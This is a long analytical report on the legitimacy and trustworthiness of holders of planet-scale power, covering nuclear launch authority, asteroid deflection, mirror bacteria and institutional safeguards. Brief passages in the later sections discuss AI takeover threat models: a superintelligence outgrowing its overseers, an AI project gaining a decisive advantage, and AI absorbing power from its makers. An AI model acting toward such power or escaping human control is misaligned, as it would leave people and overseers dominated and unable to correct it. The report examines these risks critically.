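# Whether anyone can be trusted to hold power that could harm the whole planet

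## What legitimacy and trust mean when a holder could harm the whole planet

A small number of states, companies and international bodies control, or are trying to build, capabilities that could cause *planet-scale harm*, meaning the death, ruin or lasting subjection of most of humanity. A *holder* is any person, state, company or international body that controls such a capability, whether or not it ever uses it. Nuclear arsenals are the oldest of these capabilities. Engineered pathogens, the means to redirect asteroids, deliberate intervention in the climate and advanced artificial intelligence raise the same worry to different degrees. Whether anyone can have a right to such power is a question for political philosophy, but the answer also depends on how often people and organisations fail.

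### One president's power to launch

The president of the United States can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's consent, a power that specialists call sole authority. Neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order, according to *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024), a Congressional Research Service briefing that treats the power as inherent in the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. Knight-Boyle's *All the King's Weapons* (2025) finds instead that the power comes largely from policy tradition, which the National Security Council first put in writing in 1948. John F. Kennedy seems to have seen it the same way. Knight-Boyle quotes him as saying in 1962 that logic gave no reason for the president to have the decision, and that "History had given him this power."

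Every president since Harry Truman has had the power to use nuclear weapons in war. None has used them, but having the power has its own consequences. Kos found in *A Sobering Duty* that many presidents relied on nuclear threats to deter or coerce other states while trying to avoid any launch. Weapons that nobody means to use can also go off by mistake. Someone who thinks every launch would be a crime could therefore still defend keeping the weapons as a deterrent, while someone else could object even to keeping them.

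Mistakes need separate treatment from malice. Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, calls the two dangers "error" and "terror". In the paper's example of error, 500 people each have a button that would destroy everything, and each has a 1 percent chance per decade of pressing it by accident. If the accidents are independent, the chance that at least one person presses the button is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99 percent per decade. Even a single holder with the same failure rate would have a nearly 10 percent chance of pressing it over a century. Good character is little help against this danger, since Torres sees no apparent connection between being moral and avoiding errors.

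False alarms fall between the two, because a president could deliberately order a launch in response to an attack that wasn't happening. The Congressional Research Service notes that some analysts point out that the United States received false warnings of nuclear attack several times during the Cold War, and that a president who had responded to one within a missile's half-hour flight time would have started a global nuclear war. Defenders of the present system rightly reply that the president can always choose to wait, but that leaves the decision entirely to one person's judgement, in what may be less than ten minutes.

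A holder might have to show judgement, accountability and reliability. Judgement is the ability to decide well whether and when to use the power. Accountability means having to answer to others who can inspect, sanction or remove the holder. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, follows the political scientist Mark Bovens in dividing accountability into transparency, exposure to penalties and a duty to justify decisions. Reliability means performing as intended every time, without lapses of attention, health or equipment.

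Presidents have shown these qualities separately. Kos found that most were horrified by the war plans their officials showed them, which is some evidence of judgement. They also consulted advisers but didn't always take the advice, and nothing in the system obliged them to. After the 1981 attempt on Ronald Reagan's life, hospital staff threw away his clothes with the card carrying his nuclear codes, which the FBI later recovered from a hospital bin. That was a failure of reliability, not evidence of how well Reagan would have chosen in a crisis. Richard Nixon eventually answered to Congress and resigned, but he had kept sole authority through the earlier period of heavy drinking and erratic behaviour that Knight-Boyle describes. More recently, Slovic and McDermott (2026) questioned only the president's judgement. In *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*, written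 during the war with Iran, they argued that he exhibits many psychological characteristics that may trigger unwise use of nuclear weapons. If they are right, a perfectly reliable launch system increases the danger, because it would carry out an unwise order.

Fixing one quality can even damage another. Dumbacher recounts in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that Truman put sole presidential authority into practice to limit what his generals could do, and that special locks have prevented unauthorised use of nuclear weapons since the 1960s. These measures dealt with the rogue commander, but they left one person able to order an unwise first strike with nobody able to stop it, which reformers now want to change.

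### Legitimacy as a belief and as a right

The sociologist Max Weber treated legitimacy as a fact about what people believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains that, in this sense, a regime is legitimate when its people have faith in it because it is old, because they are devoted to its leaders or because they trust its legality. Polls can measure something close to this. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Most Americans Are Uncomfortable with the Policy of Nuclear Sole Authority* reports a survey in which 61 percent of Americans were somewhat or very uncomfortable with the president's sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. But people can be uncomfortable with this policy and still believe the president has a right to that power, and the survey leaves out people in other countries whom a nuclear war would affect.

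Most philosophers instead use *legitimacy* to mean the right to hold or use power, as distinct from a widespread belief in that right. A population can be wrong about whether someone has it. This report uses the word in the philosophers' sense from here on. The philosopher A. John Simmons holds that an argument for having states rather than none does not give any particular state a right to rule. By the same reasoning, an argument that somebody ought to hold a nuclear deterrent does not give whoever has one a right to it.

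Philosophers have developed four main accounts of where the right to hold power comes from, chiefly for states and their own citizens. A holder of planet-scale power endangers people it does not govern, so each account has to be extended to cover them.

Consent is the oldest of the four in this debate. John Locke held that nobody comes under another's political power without agreeing to it, but he allowed that living in a country could count as tacit agreement, since few people ever agree explicitly. David Hume's reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) retells it, compares the citizen to someone carried aboard a ship against their will, who does not consent to the captain's authority by staying on board when the alternative is a stormy sea. Defenders of tacit consent answer that people do bind themselves to avoid terrible outcomes, as soldiers do when they promise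 to lay down their arms. But those soldiers make an actual promise, which people who merely stay in a country do not. A holder of planet-scale power would need real agreement from people on every continent, who have no way of moving out of range. Even that agreement would be limited by Locke's own rule that consent cannot empower any authority "to destroy, enslave, or designedly impoverish" its subjects. People could therefore consent at most to someone holding the weapons as protection, and not to a use that destroyed them.

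Democratic accounts hold that the right to hold power comes from a fair procedure. Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought that laws lack legitimacy without the active participation of citizens, and later theorists in this line ask for a process open equally to all relevant persons. Whether a holder is legitimate then depends on who counts as relevant. If only the people a government rules have a claim, an elected American president is fairly legitimate, although voters choose the person and have no part in the decision to launch. If everyone at serious risk has a claim, the American electorate is a small fraction of the people who should have a say. Even a holder with good results and superb judgement would still need authorisation from the people exposed to its power. Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund's "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of thinking that knowing better gives someone the right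 to command.

In *The Problem of Authority*, Joseph Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to that of another. He defends the view that authority exists to serve the people who must obey it. An authority is legitimate over someone if that person would act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by deciding alone, unless it is more important that they decide for themselves. A competent holder could pass this test more easily, because people everywhere have reason to avoid nuclear war and pandemics, and an international body that set good rules for laboratories could help them do so. But the test applies to directives, and a state that quietly keeps a stockpile issues none to the foreigners it endangers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives a counterexample from Thomas Christiano, in which George, an opponent of the Nazis, agrees to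 run their chemical weapons factory because he will run it badly. Obeying them is the best way for George to act on his own reasons, so Raz's test seems to give the Nazis authority over him. Nathan Adams would repair the account by also requiring an authority to be sufficiently trustworthy and to accept the responsibility that comes with its power.

Philip Pettit argues against domination, which he defines as being subject to another's unchecked power to interfere with you, even if the other never uses it. A slave with a kind master is still dominated in this sense. On Pettit's view, power does not dominate people who share equally in controlling it. Of the four accounts, this one bears most directly on holding power, as opposed to using it, since a president who would never launch nuclear weapons still has the capacity to do so. By Pettit's standard, a holder would have to give everyone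 it could harm some effective means of contesting and restraining what it does. Rival arsenals restrain the president to some extent, but the governments of the rival states control that restraint, and a farmer in a country without nuclear weapons has no share in it.

### Trust and trustworthiness

A holder could have the right to its power and still handle it badly, so people also ask whether they can trust it. The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance. Immanuel Kant's neighbours could set their clocks by his walks, but if he had overslept, he would have disappointed them without betraying them. For Baier, trusting someone means counting on their goodwill, which leaves room for betrayal. Trusting a holder in this sense would mean counting on its goodwill towards billions of people it will never meet. The political scientist Russell Hardin argued that I trust you when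 I think you have your own reasons to take my interests seriously, typically because you want our relationship to last. On this account, it matters whether the holder needs other people for anything, since one strong enough to do without them would lose much of its reason to treat them well. There are other competing accounts, and philosophers also dispute how trust relates to monitoring, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*. That dispute matters in practice because a state that lets inspectors in at any hour asks for less trust than one that offers only its word.

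A holder is trustworthy if it is in fact competent, well-meaning and reliable, whether or not others trust it. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, calls the common aim of having more trust misconceived. Placing more trust in an untrustworthy holder only leaves people more exposed. In the British Academy's *Trust Trustworthiness Transparency*, O'Neill says people should judge "honesty, competence, and reliability". She ties that judgement to specific matters, according to REF's *O'Neill 1*, a summary of her work written for the British assessment of university research. This is important for planet-scale power because a government's good record on pensions is weak evidence about how it would handle a missile warning, and no government has much of a record on the decisions that matter most.

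A holder can have either trustworthiness or legitimacy without the other. A general who seized an arsenal in a coup might look after it impeccably, while an elected leader with every right to command it might be a drunk. Adams's revision of Raz's account makes trustworthiness a condition of legitimacy, but on a pure consent or democratic account, the drunk leader keeps the right to command the arsenal until someone takes it away.

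### A high threshold or a ceiling

How much confidence in a holder is enough depends on what happens if that confidence is misplaced. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, mentions Michael Bratman's example of someone who sincerely believes that a very tall ladder is stable but refuses to act on that belief until they have checked, because they are about to climb it. The *trust threshold* is the level of confidence in a holder's good conduct above which letting it hold the power is justified. Nearly everyone agrees that this threshold rises with the stakes, since the tolerable chance of failure shrinks as the harm grows.

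People disagree about whether it can always be met. Some think it can, given good enough people, institutions and machinery, because planet-scale power differs from other dangerous power only in degree and needs proportionately better safeguards. Others think there is a *ceiling*, a level of power that no holder should have however good the evidence in that holder's favour. Two quite different arguments lead to a ceiling, and they need different replies.

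One of them is about knowledge. A holder might be trustworthy and yet be unable to show it to the standard the stakes require. Fourteen presidents have controlled nuclear weapons over some eighty years without a nuclear war, which rules out gross unreliability but is weak evidence against a yearly risk of one in a thousand. The argument also needs a premise about why others' knowledge matters. Raz supplies one by holding that a body can be an authority only if its subjects can know that it meets the conditions. Placani doubts that they ever can. She argues that meeting Raz's conditions gives people a reason to act as if the authority were legitimate, but not a reason to believe that it is. Her example is the board of a yacht club, so if her objection succeeds, it applies to the yacht club as much as to the nuclear state and cannot by itself show that planet-scale power is special. The difference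 has to come from the stakes, since club members who wrongly follow the board lose very little. Bratman's climber can at least test the ladder, but a knowledge ceiling rests on the claim that for some kinds of power no adequate test exists. Better inspection or a longer record could in principle prove that claim wrong.

The other argument is moral, and no test would answer it. If an infallible oracle certified that a certain government would never misuse its arsenal or lose control of it, the knowledge ceiling would disappear. Someone who shares Pettit's objection to domination would still say that the government wrongs everyone else by keeping them at its mercy. This objection alone does not prove that *nobody* may hold the power, because Pettit allows for power under shared control. A true ceiling also requires that no control could be effective at this scale, perhaps because a launch is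 over before anyone can contest it, or because the holder has become more capable than its overseers. Rost examines an extreme version of the second possibility, an artificial superintelligence with limited governing powers, and concludes that better institutional design would not remove the domination so long as the gap in ability is permanent. It is much less clear whether human holders of nuclear or biological weapons are in a similar position, because their overseers can understand them and are limited mostly by time and access.

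People who accept much of this still reach four different conclusions. Some hold that no one may have power on this scale, because no holder could show that it is safe or because holding such power wrongs everyone else. Others think institutions can hold it if they are competent and truly answerable, as democracies try to be with their armed forces. A third group believes one careful holder is safer than many, since each additional holder adds another chance of malice or error. A fourth group would divide the power or place it under joint ownership so that nobody could use it alone.

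## The view that no one may hold such power

### Weapons that no population can authorise

Elaine Scarry, a literary scholar at Harvard, argues in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) that no government can legitimately hold nuclear weapons, however carefully it guards them. Most people accept that someone could set the weapons off by accident or steal them, but Scarry thinks the debate has missed the biggest danger. In Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy*, she says this danger is the belief that some possession of these weapons is "legitimate" and that government oversight makes people safe.

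Her case rests on what she calls out-of-ratio weapons, which let a very small number of people kill a very large number. It runs roughly like this:

1. People enter a social contract to stop injuring one another. It works by putting obstacles in the way of injury, mainly by requiring many people to agree first.
2. War injures more people than anything else humans do on purpose, so a population must be able to authorise it or refuse it.
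3. A handful of people can fire an out-of-ratio weapon, so the population has no part in authorising its use.
4. A state that holds such weapons has therefore left the social contract, whoever governs it and however well.
5. No reform of the government can repair this, so every country must get rid of the weapons.

The trouble lies in how the weapon works, so a wiser president wouldn't help. As Scarry explained to Ablow (2019) in *An Interview with Elaine Scarry*, a launch requires only a tiny number of people, which shuts out Congress and the public.

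Scarry reads the US Constitution as limiting war in two ways. First, Article I requires Congress to declare it. By her count, Congress did so in five wars, from the War of 1812 to the Second World War, and it has made no formal declaration since the invention of atomic weapons. Second, citizens have to do the fighting. She reads the Second Amendment, which most Americans know as a right to own guns, as spreading responsibility for the country's arms across the adult population. Soldiers can refuse to fight, which limits a president who needs an army but not one who can use missiles instead. She says that 250,000 soldiers deserted from the Confederate army, and that Winston Churchill complained after the First World War that his soldiers wouldn't let him intervene in Russia.

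Secrecy makes it harder still for the public to consent. Scarry lists nine occasions on which presidents from Eisenhower to Nixon considered using nuclear weapons or came close to it. At the time, the public knew about only one of them, the Cuban missile crisis. In a 2004 poll, most Americans guessed that their country had about 200 nuclear weapons; the true number was in the thousands. It is hard to justify the arsenal by the public's tacit consent when people don't know what their government holds.

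But elected governments do many things their citizens never vote on, and nobody concludes that all of them are illegitimate. *Bomb Control*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that Congress has delegated to the president authority to react quickly in an emergency. It also criticizes Scarry for overlooking the Roman Republic, which allowed a constitutional dictator in emergencies, and the later doctrine that a ruler may act alone to preserve the state.

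Scarry has a good answer to this for the *use* of nuclear weapons. People can accept delegation because they can undo it. A Roman dictator's term ended after six months, and voters can remove a government that has misused its powers. But after a large nuclear war, there may be no voters left to remove it. The answer is much weaker for the *possession* of nuclear weapons. Congress votes on the arsenal's funding every year, and voters can elect people who promise to shrink it. The reviewer points out that the world's stockpile fell from more than 60,000 warheads in the late 1980s to about 10,000 in 2015, so governments have been able to reverse at least part of the buildup.

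Her history also doesn't account for Korea and Vietnam. Congress never declared war in either case, and the United States fought both wars with conventional weapons and large numbers of conscripts. Nuclear weapons may have helped to weaken Congress, but they can't be the whole reason it stopped declaring wars.

The fifth premise is the one I-beam of the argument that carries the ceiling, and it looks overstated.

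The president has only minutes to decide because land-based missiles are vulnerable to a first strike. The reviewer proposes taking those missiles off high alert, which would give a president hours or days to consult Congress while submarines could still retaliate. Scarry wants Congress to impeach any president who goes to war without a declaration. If such reforms can bring Congress back into the decision, they would restore the first brake, but not the second, the need for many citizens to agree to fight, because a launch would still need only a few crews. But a professional air force already lets a government bomb another country without asking most of its citizens to fight, so this second objection either applies to much of modern warfare too or rests on nuclear weapons being an extreme case of something people already tolerate.

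Deterrence is a harder problem for her. *Absolute power*, a review in Business Standard that first ran in the New York Times, calls the question of why no one has dared to use the weapons since 1945 "the crux of the matter" and says that Scarry doesn't address it. If fear of retaliation has prevented wars between great powers, the weapons have served the purpose that her first premise gives to the social contract. Scarry told Ablow that it is "almost inconceivable" that nuclear war won't happen. If she's right, deterrence only postpones the injury. But her claim is about probabilities, and social contract theory can't establish it.

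The same reviewer complains that she never explains why Americans put up with the arrangement. She has since told Ablow that people lack basic facts, treat a future disaster as unreal, and find it much harder to feel for millions of victims than for two or three. These explanations may well be true, but some citizens may also fully understand the arsenal and want to keep it.

### The treaty banning nuclear weapons

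Someone who accepts Scarry's whole argument still has to say who disarms first. She wants the nuclear states to act together, and most of the world's governments have already agreed on a legal route. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017 and in force since 2021, forbids its members to develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use the weapons. No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty, which had 75 states parties and 26 further signatories at the end of November 2026, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026).

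A nuclear-armed state could join the treaty before disarming. It would then have to destroy its weapons under a legally binding plan with deadlines and verification, according to the treaty text reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026). It must submit the plan within 60 days, negotiate it with an international authority and get the other members' approval. A willing state would therefore know how to disarm, but it would have no assurance that its rivals would follow. South Africa dismantled its own weapons, and Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus gave up the Soviet ones on their territory. Russia's later invasion of Ukraine has made Ukraine's example much less encouraging.

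Members of the nuclear ban treaty held their first review conference in New York, which ended on 4 December 2026. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reported that they adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus, and agreed on a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing without settling its long-term funding. In the declaration, quoted in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026), they attacked "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies". Melissa Parke, who directs the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, made the case for a limit on such power more bluntly at the opening: "There is no such thing as the responsible management of a genocidal capability."

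The conference's president, Xolisa Mabhongo of South Africa, said it defies credibility that states could keep nuclear weapons forever and never use them, by design or by accident. Arithmetic supports him if the yearly risk stays constant. At one in a thousand each year, the chance of at least one nuclear war over a thousand years is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. The argument would fail if the yearly risk kept falling fast enough, but recent events give little reason to expect that. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals expired in February 2026 without a successor.

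On a democratic account of legitimacy, the treaty has some weight even without the nuclear states, because many of the governments at risk have used it to refuse to authorise anyone's arsenal. But those governments gave up no weapons by joining, and some states that have not joined rely on an ally's arsenal for their defence. The treaty is good evidence that much of the world rejects the nuclear states' claim to a right to these weapons, but weaker evidence about what would happen if those states gave them up.

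### Living at another's sufferance

Scarry mostly asks whether a government's own citizens can authorise its weapons. An argument from domination takes in everyone whom a holder could overpower, including foreigners. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI, centralization, and the One Ring*, applies it to a single project that develops highly capable AI before anyone else. The steps are these:

1. Such a project might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so great that its holder can get its way against all others and keep doing so.
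2. Everyone else, governments included, would then live at its sufferance.
3. Living at someone's sufferance is bad even if they are benevolent, as Pettit also holds.
4. There is therefore a reason not to create such a project, and good intentions do not remove it.

The title of *AI, centralization, and the One Ring* refers to J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, in which a ring gives its bearer the power to dominate others and several wise characters refuse to take it. Cotton-Barratt also worries that power corrupts, but the four steps above don't depend on that. In a comment on the piece, Cotton-Barratt wrote that this part of the case gives reasons not to make the Ring, more or less regardless of what happens later.

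The argument does not condemn all inequality of power. Cotton-Barratt thinks it is legitimate to win people over to one's values, or to get rich by selling them things. In both cases other people can refuse, but they no longer can once a project is strong enough to overrule them all. Cotton-Barratt thinks a coalition of many countries would be better than one company, but it would still need real agreement from citizens, which would be hard to get if the technology were moving fast.

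Cotton-Barratt calls the essay deliberately one-sided and does not ask for a ban. The essay grants that a single project might be inevitable, or might be the best option available if competing projects would neglect safety. This is a large concession, because if one company's restraint lets a less scrupulous one take the lead, people end up dominated anyway, and the argument gives the first company little guidance. The argument works much better as a reason for everyone to hold back together. It also needs some way to weigh domination against other harms. If a benevolent project could prevent a pandemic that would kill a billion people, someone could agree that being at the project's mercy is a wrong and still think it worth accepting.

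In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) wants governments to close off the route to superintelligence. He disputes the assumption that anyone would hold the power, because he expects such AI to absorb power rather than grant it to its makers.

### Asteroids that could be steered either way

A capability can be dangerous even when its builders want it only for protection. Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro argued in *Dangers of asteroid deflection* (1994) that anyone who can reliably push an asteroid off a course towards Earth can also push a harmless asteroid onto one.

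They then compared the risk of an impact with the risk that deflection technology would be misused. In *Pale Blue Dot*, published the same year, Sagan put the chance that an impact would kill much of humanity in the next century at almost one in a thousand. He thought the technology was more likely to fall into the wrong hands in that time, whether those of mass-murdering dictators, religious fanatics or careless technicians. Because impacts are rare and misuse could come soon, he favoured searching for asteroids now and leaving the means of deflection until later. Astronomers have since found about 95 percent of the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre, and none is on course to hit in the coming century. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), puts the remaining risk from asteroids between one and ten kilometres wide at about one in 120,000 over that century. On this comparison, a permanent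 deflection system is considerably harder to justify than it was in 1994.

Planetary defence researchers have replied that aiming an asteroid at Earth is much harder than deflecting one. A push along an asteroid's path shifts its position when it reaches Earth by roughly three times the change in speed multiplied by the time since the push. A change of one centimetre per second, made ten years ahead, shifts it by about 9,500 kilometres, more than Earth's radius and enough to turn a direct hit into a miss. An asteroid due to pass a million kilometres away would need a push about a hundred times stronger to hit Earth. Aiming also requires more precision, because the asteroid has to hit a planet less than 13,000 kilometres wide rather than just miss it.

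However, suitable asteroids do pass near Earth. A circle with a radius of a million kilometres has about 25,000 times the area of Earth's disc. If asteroids a kilometre wide hit Earth about once in 500,000 years, one should pass within a million kilometres roughly every twenty years. A better reply is that an attacker would have to wait years for the impact, while astronomers everywhere could watch the asteroid coming and another space agency might push it away again. A government that wants to threaten its enemies has missiles that arrive within the hour. The remaining dangers are a mistake or an attacker who wants to kill everyone, and both are less likely than an ordinary war.

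The former astronaut Russell Schweickart argued in 2004 that the real dilemma of asteroid deflection is the risk of moving the disaster from one country to another. Deflecting an asteroid moves its predicted point of impact across Earth's surface until the asteroid would miss the planet, so a mission that fails halfway could put a different country in its path. He worries about who gets to decide, even when everyone involved means well.

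Governments have run modest tests. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that posed no threat, and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. Aiming an asteroid at Earth would take far more capability than that. Sagan and Ostro's argument still counts against keeping a powerful system ready for decades with nothing to deflect, but it counts very little against building one once astronomers have found an asteroid heading for Earth.

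### Mirror bacteria

Biologists have gone further than planetary scientists and argued that nobody should build mirror bacteria. Many of the molecules in living things can take a left-handed or a right-handed form, and life uses almost exclusively one form of each. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that amino acids are left-handed and sugars right-handed. In a mirror bacterium, all these molecules would be reversed.

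In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against making a mirror bacterium in a *Science* article accompanied by a 299-page technical report. Immune systems might fail to fight such a bacterium, and the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not affect it. The group could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans, according to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* notes that some of the scientists had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it. Giving up their own goal makes them unusually credible, although nobody was close to reaching it. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* reports an estimate that it was more than ten years away.

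Scientists had little to lose by stopping work toward a living mirror cell. Mirror molecules could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make them without creating such a cell. The Public Health Agency of Canada expects no benefits from mirror organisms and, in May 2026, described a growing global consensus that nobody should pursue research supporting their creation.

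Official bodies have mostly agreed with the warning, but it has not yet led to binding law. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and two funders, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, have said they won't pay for work aimed at mirror organisms, according to ECOticias. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments, which could prepare the way for regulation. In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to develop mirror life is growing, and that further progress could let a wider range of people attempt it. According to BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026), a ban under the Biological Weapons Convention and limits on the sale of long mirror-DNA sequences are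 still under consideration.

Researchers also disagree about where a ban should begin. Ribosomes are the parts of a cell that assemble proteins. A mirror ribosome would help companies manufacture mirror drugs, but it would also remove a major obstacle to making a mirror cell. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert, would rather nobody made one, but he could accept one that was never put into a cell. Sebastian Oehm, who helped write a later warning, wants the ban to begin well before the final organism, because if it began just before that point, someone who broke it only slightly would already have created the danger.

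The biochemist David Perrin doubts that mirror bacteria would be so dangerous. He says that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and that several common antibiotics should still work because they don't depend on handedness. His objections deserve testing, much of which researchers can do with mirror molecules alone. There is still a case for waiting, because the harm from being wrong about a living organism could be irreversible, while waiting does very little harm.

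*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the United States commit to not developing mirror life even if it suspects others of doing so. Nuclear strategists would find this very strange, because a country threatened with nuclear weapons may gain some protection from having its own. But a second strain of mirror bacteria would do nothing to protect a country from the first, and it could spread back to that country's own people and crops. The question of who disarms first, which causes so much trouble for the nuclear ban, therefore hardly arises with mirror life.

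### Which arguments reach a ceiling

We can test these arguments by asking whether they would still hold if the infallible oracle vouched for a particular holder. Sagan and Ostro would have no objection left, because they worried about bad or careless people getting the technology and accepted that humanity might one day need it. Their argument supports requiring a very high level of trust, and it gives a good reason not to build the system before it is needed.

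With the oracle, the case against mirror bacteria would also disappear, but real evidence could not easily take the oracle's place. Kalra and colleagues warn that the first successful experiment might also be the moment when containment becomes impossible, so a laboratory can't earn trust by making the organism and keeping it safe for a few years. This limit comes from what people can know, and it applies to every laboratory, even one with a good safety record. The scientists do allow an exception, in wording that GMWatch reproduces, if "compelling evidence emerges that mirror life would not pose extraordinary dangers". That evidence would have to be about the organism, because no evidence about the holder would be enough as long as their account of the biology holds.

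Cotton-Barratt's argument, like Pettit's, holds even given the oracle, but other reasons can outweigh it. To derive an absolute limit on power from it, one would have to show both that shared control can't work at that level of power and that escaping domination matters more than whatever the power could prevent, and Cotton-Barratt claims neither.

Scarry argues for an absolute limit on the power anyone may hold. Even a guarantee that a president was perfectly safe would not change her mind, since that president would still be deciding alone. Her argument is sound against an arsenal that one person can launch in minutes. It is much less convincing against one that stays off alert and can't be launched without a vote of Congress, because the people's representatives would then have a real chance to refuse. The people the weapons would hit would still have no say, and Scarry's appeal to the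 American Constitution can't give them one.

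## The view that accountable institutions can hold it

### Designing for knaves

Scarry's objection weakens if somebody else can refuse the president's order, and defenders of institutional control build their case on this point. They think it is a mistake to look for a trustworthy person to hold dangerous power, because nobody has to judge a leader's character correctly if rules, rivals and inspection can keep an untrustworthy one from doing harm.

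The idea goes back at least to David Hume. In *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), he advised anyone designing a constitution to assume that every man is "a knave" who cares only about his private interest. Hume didn't believe this of most people, and he admitted it was strange that a maxim could be true in politics and false in fact. He argued that people behave worse in groups. Concern for reputation restrains someone acting alone, but a party will applaud a member who does wrong on its behalf. A constitution that depends on honest officers is therefore likely to fail when the stakes are high.

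In *Federalist No. 51* (1788), an essay defending the proposed US Constitution, James Madison argued that each branch of government should have the power to resist the others, and that its members should have a selfish reason to use it. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. A senator who enjoys power will object when a president takes it away, whether or not the senator cares about liberty. Madison still regarded elections as the main control on government, with the separation of powers as a backup.

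Applied to planet-scale power, the argument goes like this:

1. Any holder that lasts for decades will at some point have incompetent, ill or malicious people in important posts.
2. Screening will miss some of them.
3. Someone it misses can do great harm only if other people cooperate or can't intervene.
4. If several people must agree before anything irreversible happens, and they fail independently of one another, they will very rarely all be bad at once.
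5. An institution can therefore be much more reliable than any of its members, and might meet the trust threshold when no individual could.

Suppose 3 percent of an organisation's staff would misuse a weapon. If two staff members chosen independently must both agree to fire it, the chance that both would misuse it is 0.03², or about one in 1,100. With four people, it is about one in 1.2 million. But these figures depend on the assumption of independence. If one cause can mislead all four people together, requiring a fifth person to agree barely lowers the risk.

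### Always and never

Nuclear custody is the most elaborate attempt to put this view into practice. In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), the political scientist Peter Feaver called its central difficulty the always/never problem, because a weapon must always fire when properly ordered and never otherwise. The Congressional Research Service quotes an official handbook that lists the same two aims, letting the president authorise nuclear use and preventing unauthorised or accidental use.

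Preventing unauthorized nuclear launches can conflict with ensuring that authorized ones succeed. A lock that stops a rogue officer can also stop a loyal one whose codes never arrive. Giving the codes to more commanders makes retaliation more certain if an attack destroys Washington, but it also lets more people start a war.

The first nuclear orders gave the military a great deal of freedom. Knight-Boyle describes a directive of July 1945, approved by the secretary of war and the army's chief of staff, that told the air force to drop the first bomb on one of four Japanese cities once the weather allowed, and to drop more as soon as they were ready. Truman had little to do with the directive, but in August he took control of any further use. For some years afterwards, a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, kept the weapons, so the armed forces would have had to obtain them before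 using them.

Civilian control determines who gives the order, while the *two-person rule* restricts the people who handle the weapons. No one may be alone with a weapon or its launch equipment, and each member of the pair must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In an underground launch centre for Minuteman missiles, two officers have to turn their keys together, and normally a crew in another centre has to do the same before a missile will launch.

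Coded locks prevent someone who has a nuclear weapon from using it without a code that is kept elsewhere. Members of Congress who toured European bases in 1960 were alarmed to find American bombs on allied aircraft guarded by little more than a lone sentry, and in 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe.

The people who run a lock can still undermine it. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman officer, wrote in 2004 that the air force had kept the missiles' codes at eight zeros until 1977 so that nothing would delay a launch. The air force denies this. Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011) reports that Blair had also worked out how to launch his missiles without authorisation, though it gives their number as 200 in one place and 150 in another. If he was right, the system had a serious flaw, and the country was relying on Blair's good character.

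Still, nobody has exploited such a hole. Rowan (2015) points out in *A Perfect Record* that, despite close calls, there has never been an accidental nuclear detonation or an unauthorised launch. This record is the best single piece of evidence for the institutional view, although luck may have contributed to it.

### Screening the people near the weapons

The United States also tries to keep unreliable people away from its weapons. The rules are in the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), a manual last amended in 2022, and ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025) describes the same criteria as current. The program works in five stages:

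1. **Choosing the posts.** Officials list the jobs that give someone access to weapons, launch systems or codes. A job that combines access with technical knowledge, such as missile crew member or submarine commander, counts as "critical". Most guards and handlers have "controlled" posts. Cooks and clerks without access need no certification.
2. **Screening.** A certifying official in the chain of command reviews the candidate's security investigation, personnel file and health records, with advice from medical staff, and then interviews the candidate in person. Warning signs include debt, unexplained wealth, heavy drinking, dishonesty and mental disorders that affect judgement. Candidates also take drug tests, and they must have a "positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty".
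3. **Watching.** The official keeps observing everyone certified. Members must report their own problems and those of their colleagues, and investigators repeat the background check every five years.
4. **Suspension.** The certifying official can take someone off nuclear duties immediately, for up to three months at first and a year in all. Anyone involved in an alcohol-related incident gets at least a suspension.
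5. **Removal.** The certifying official explains the decision in writing, and a second official, who also vets the first, must approve it. Some grounds are automatic, such as drug trafficking or *ever* having used a drug that could cause flashbacks. The certifying official's loss of confidence in someone is also enough.

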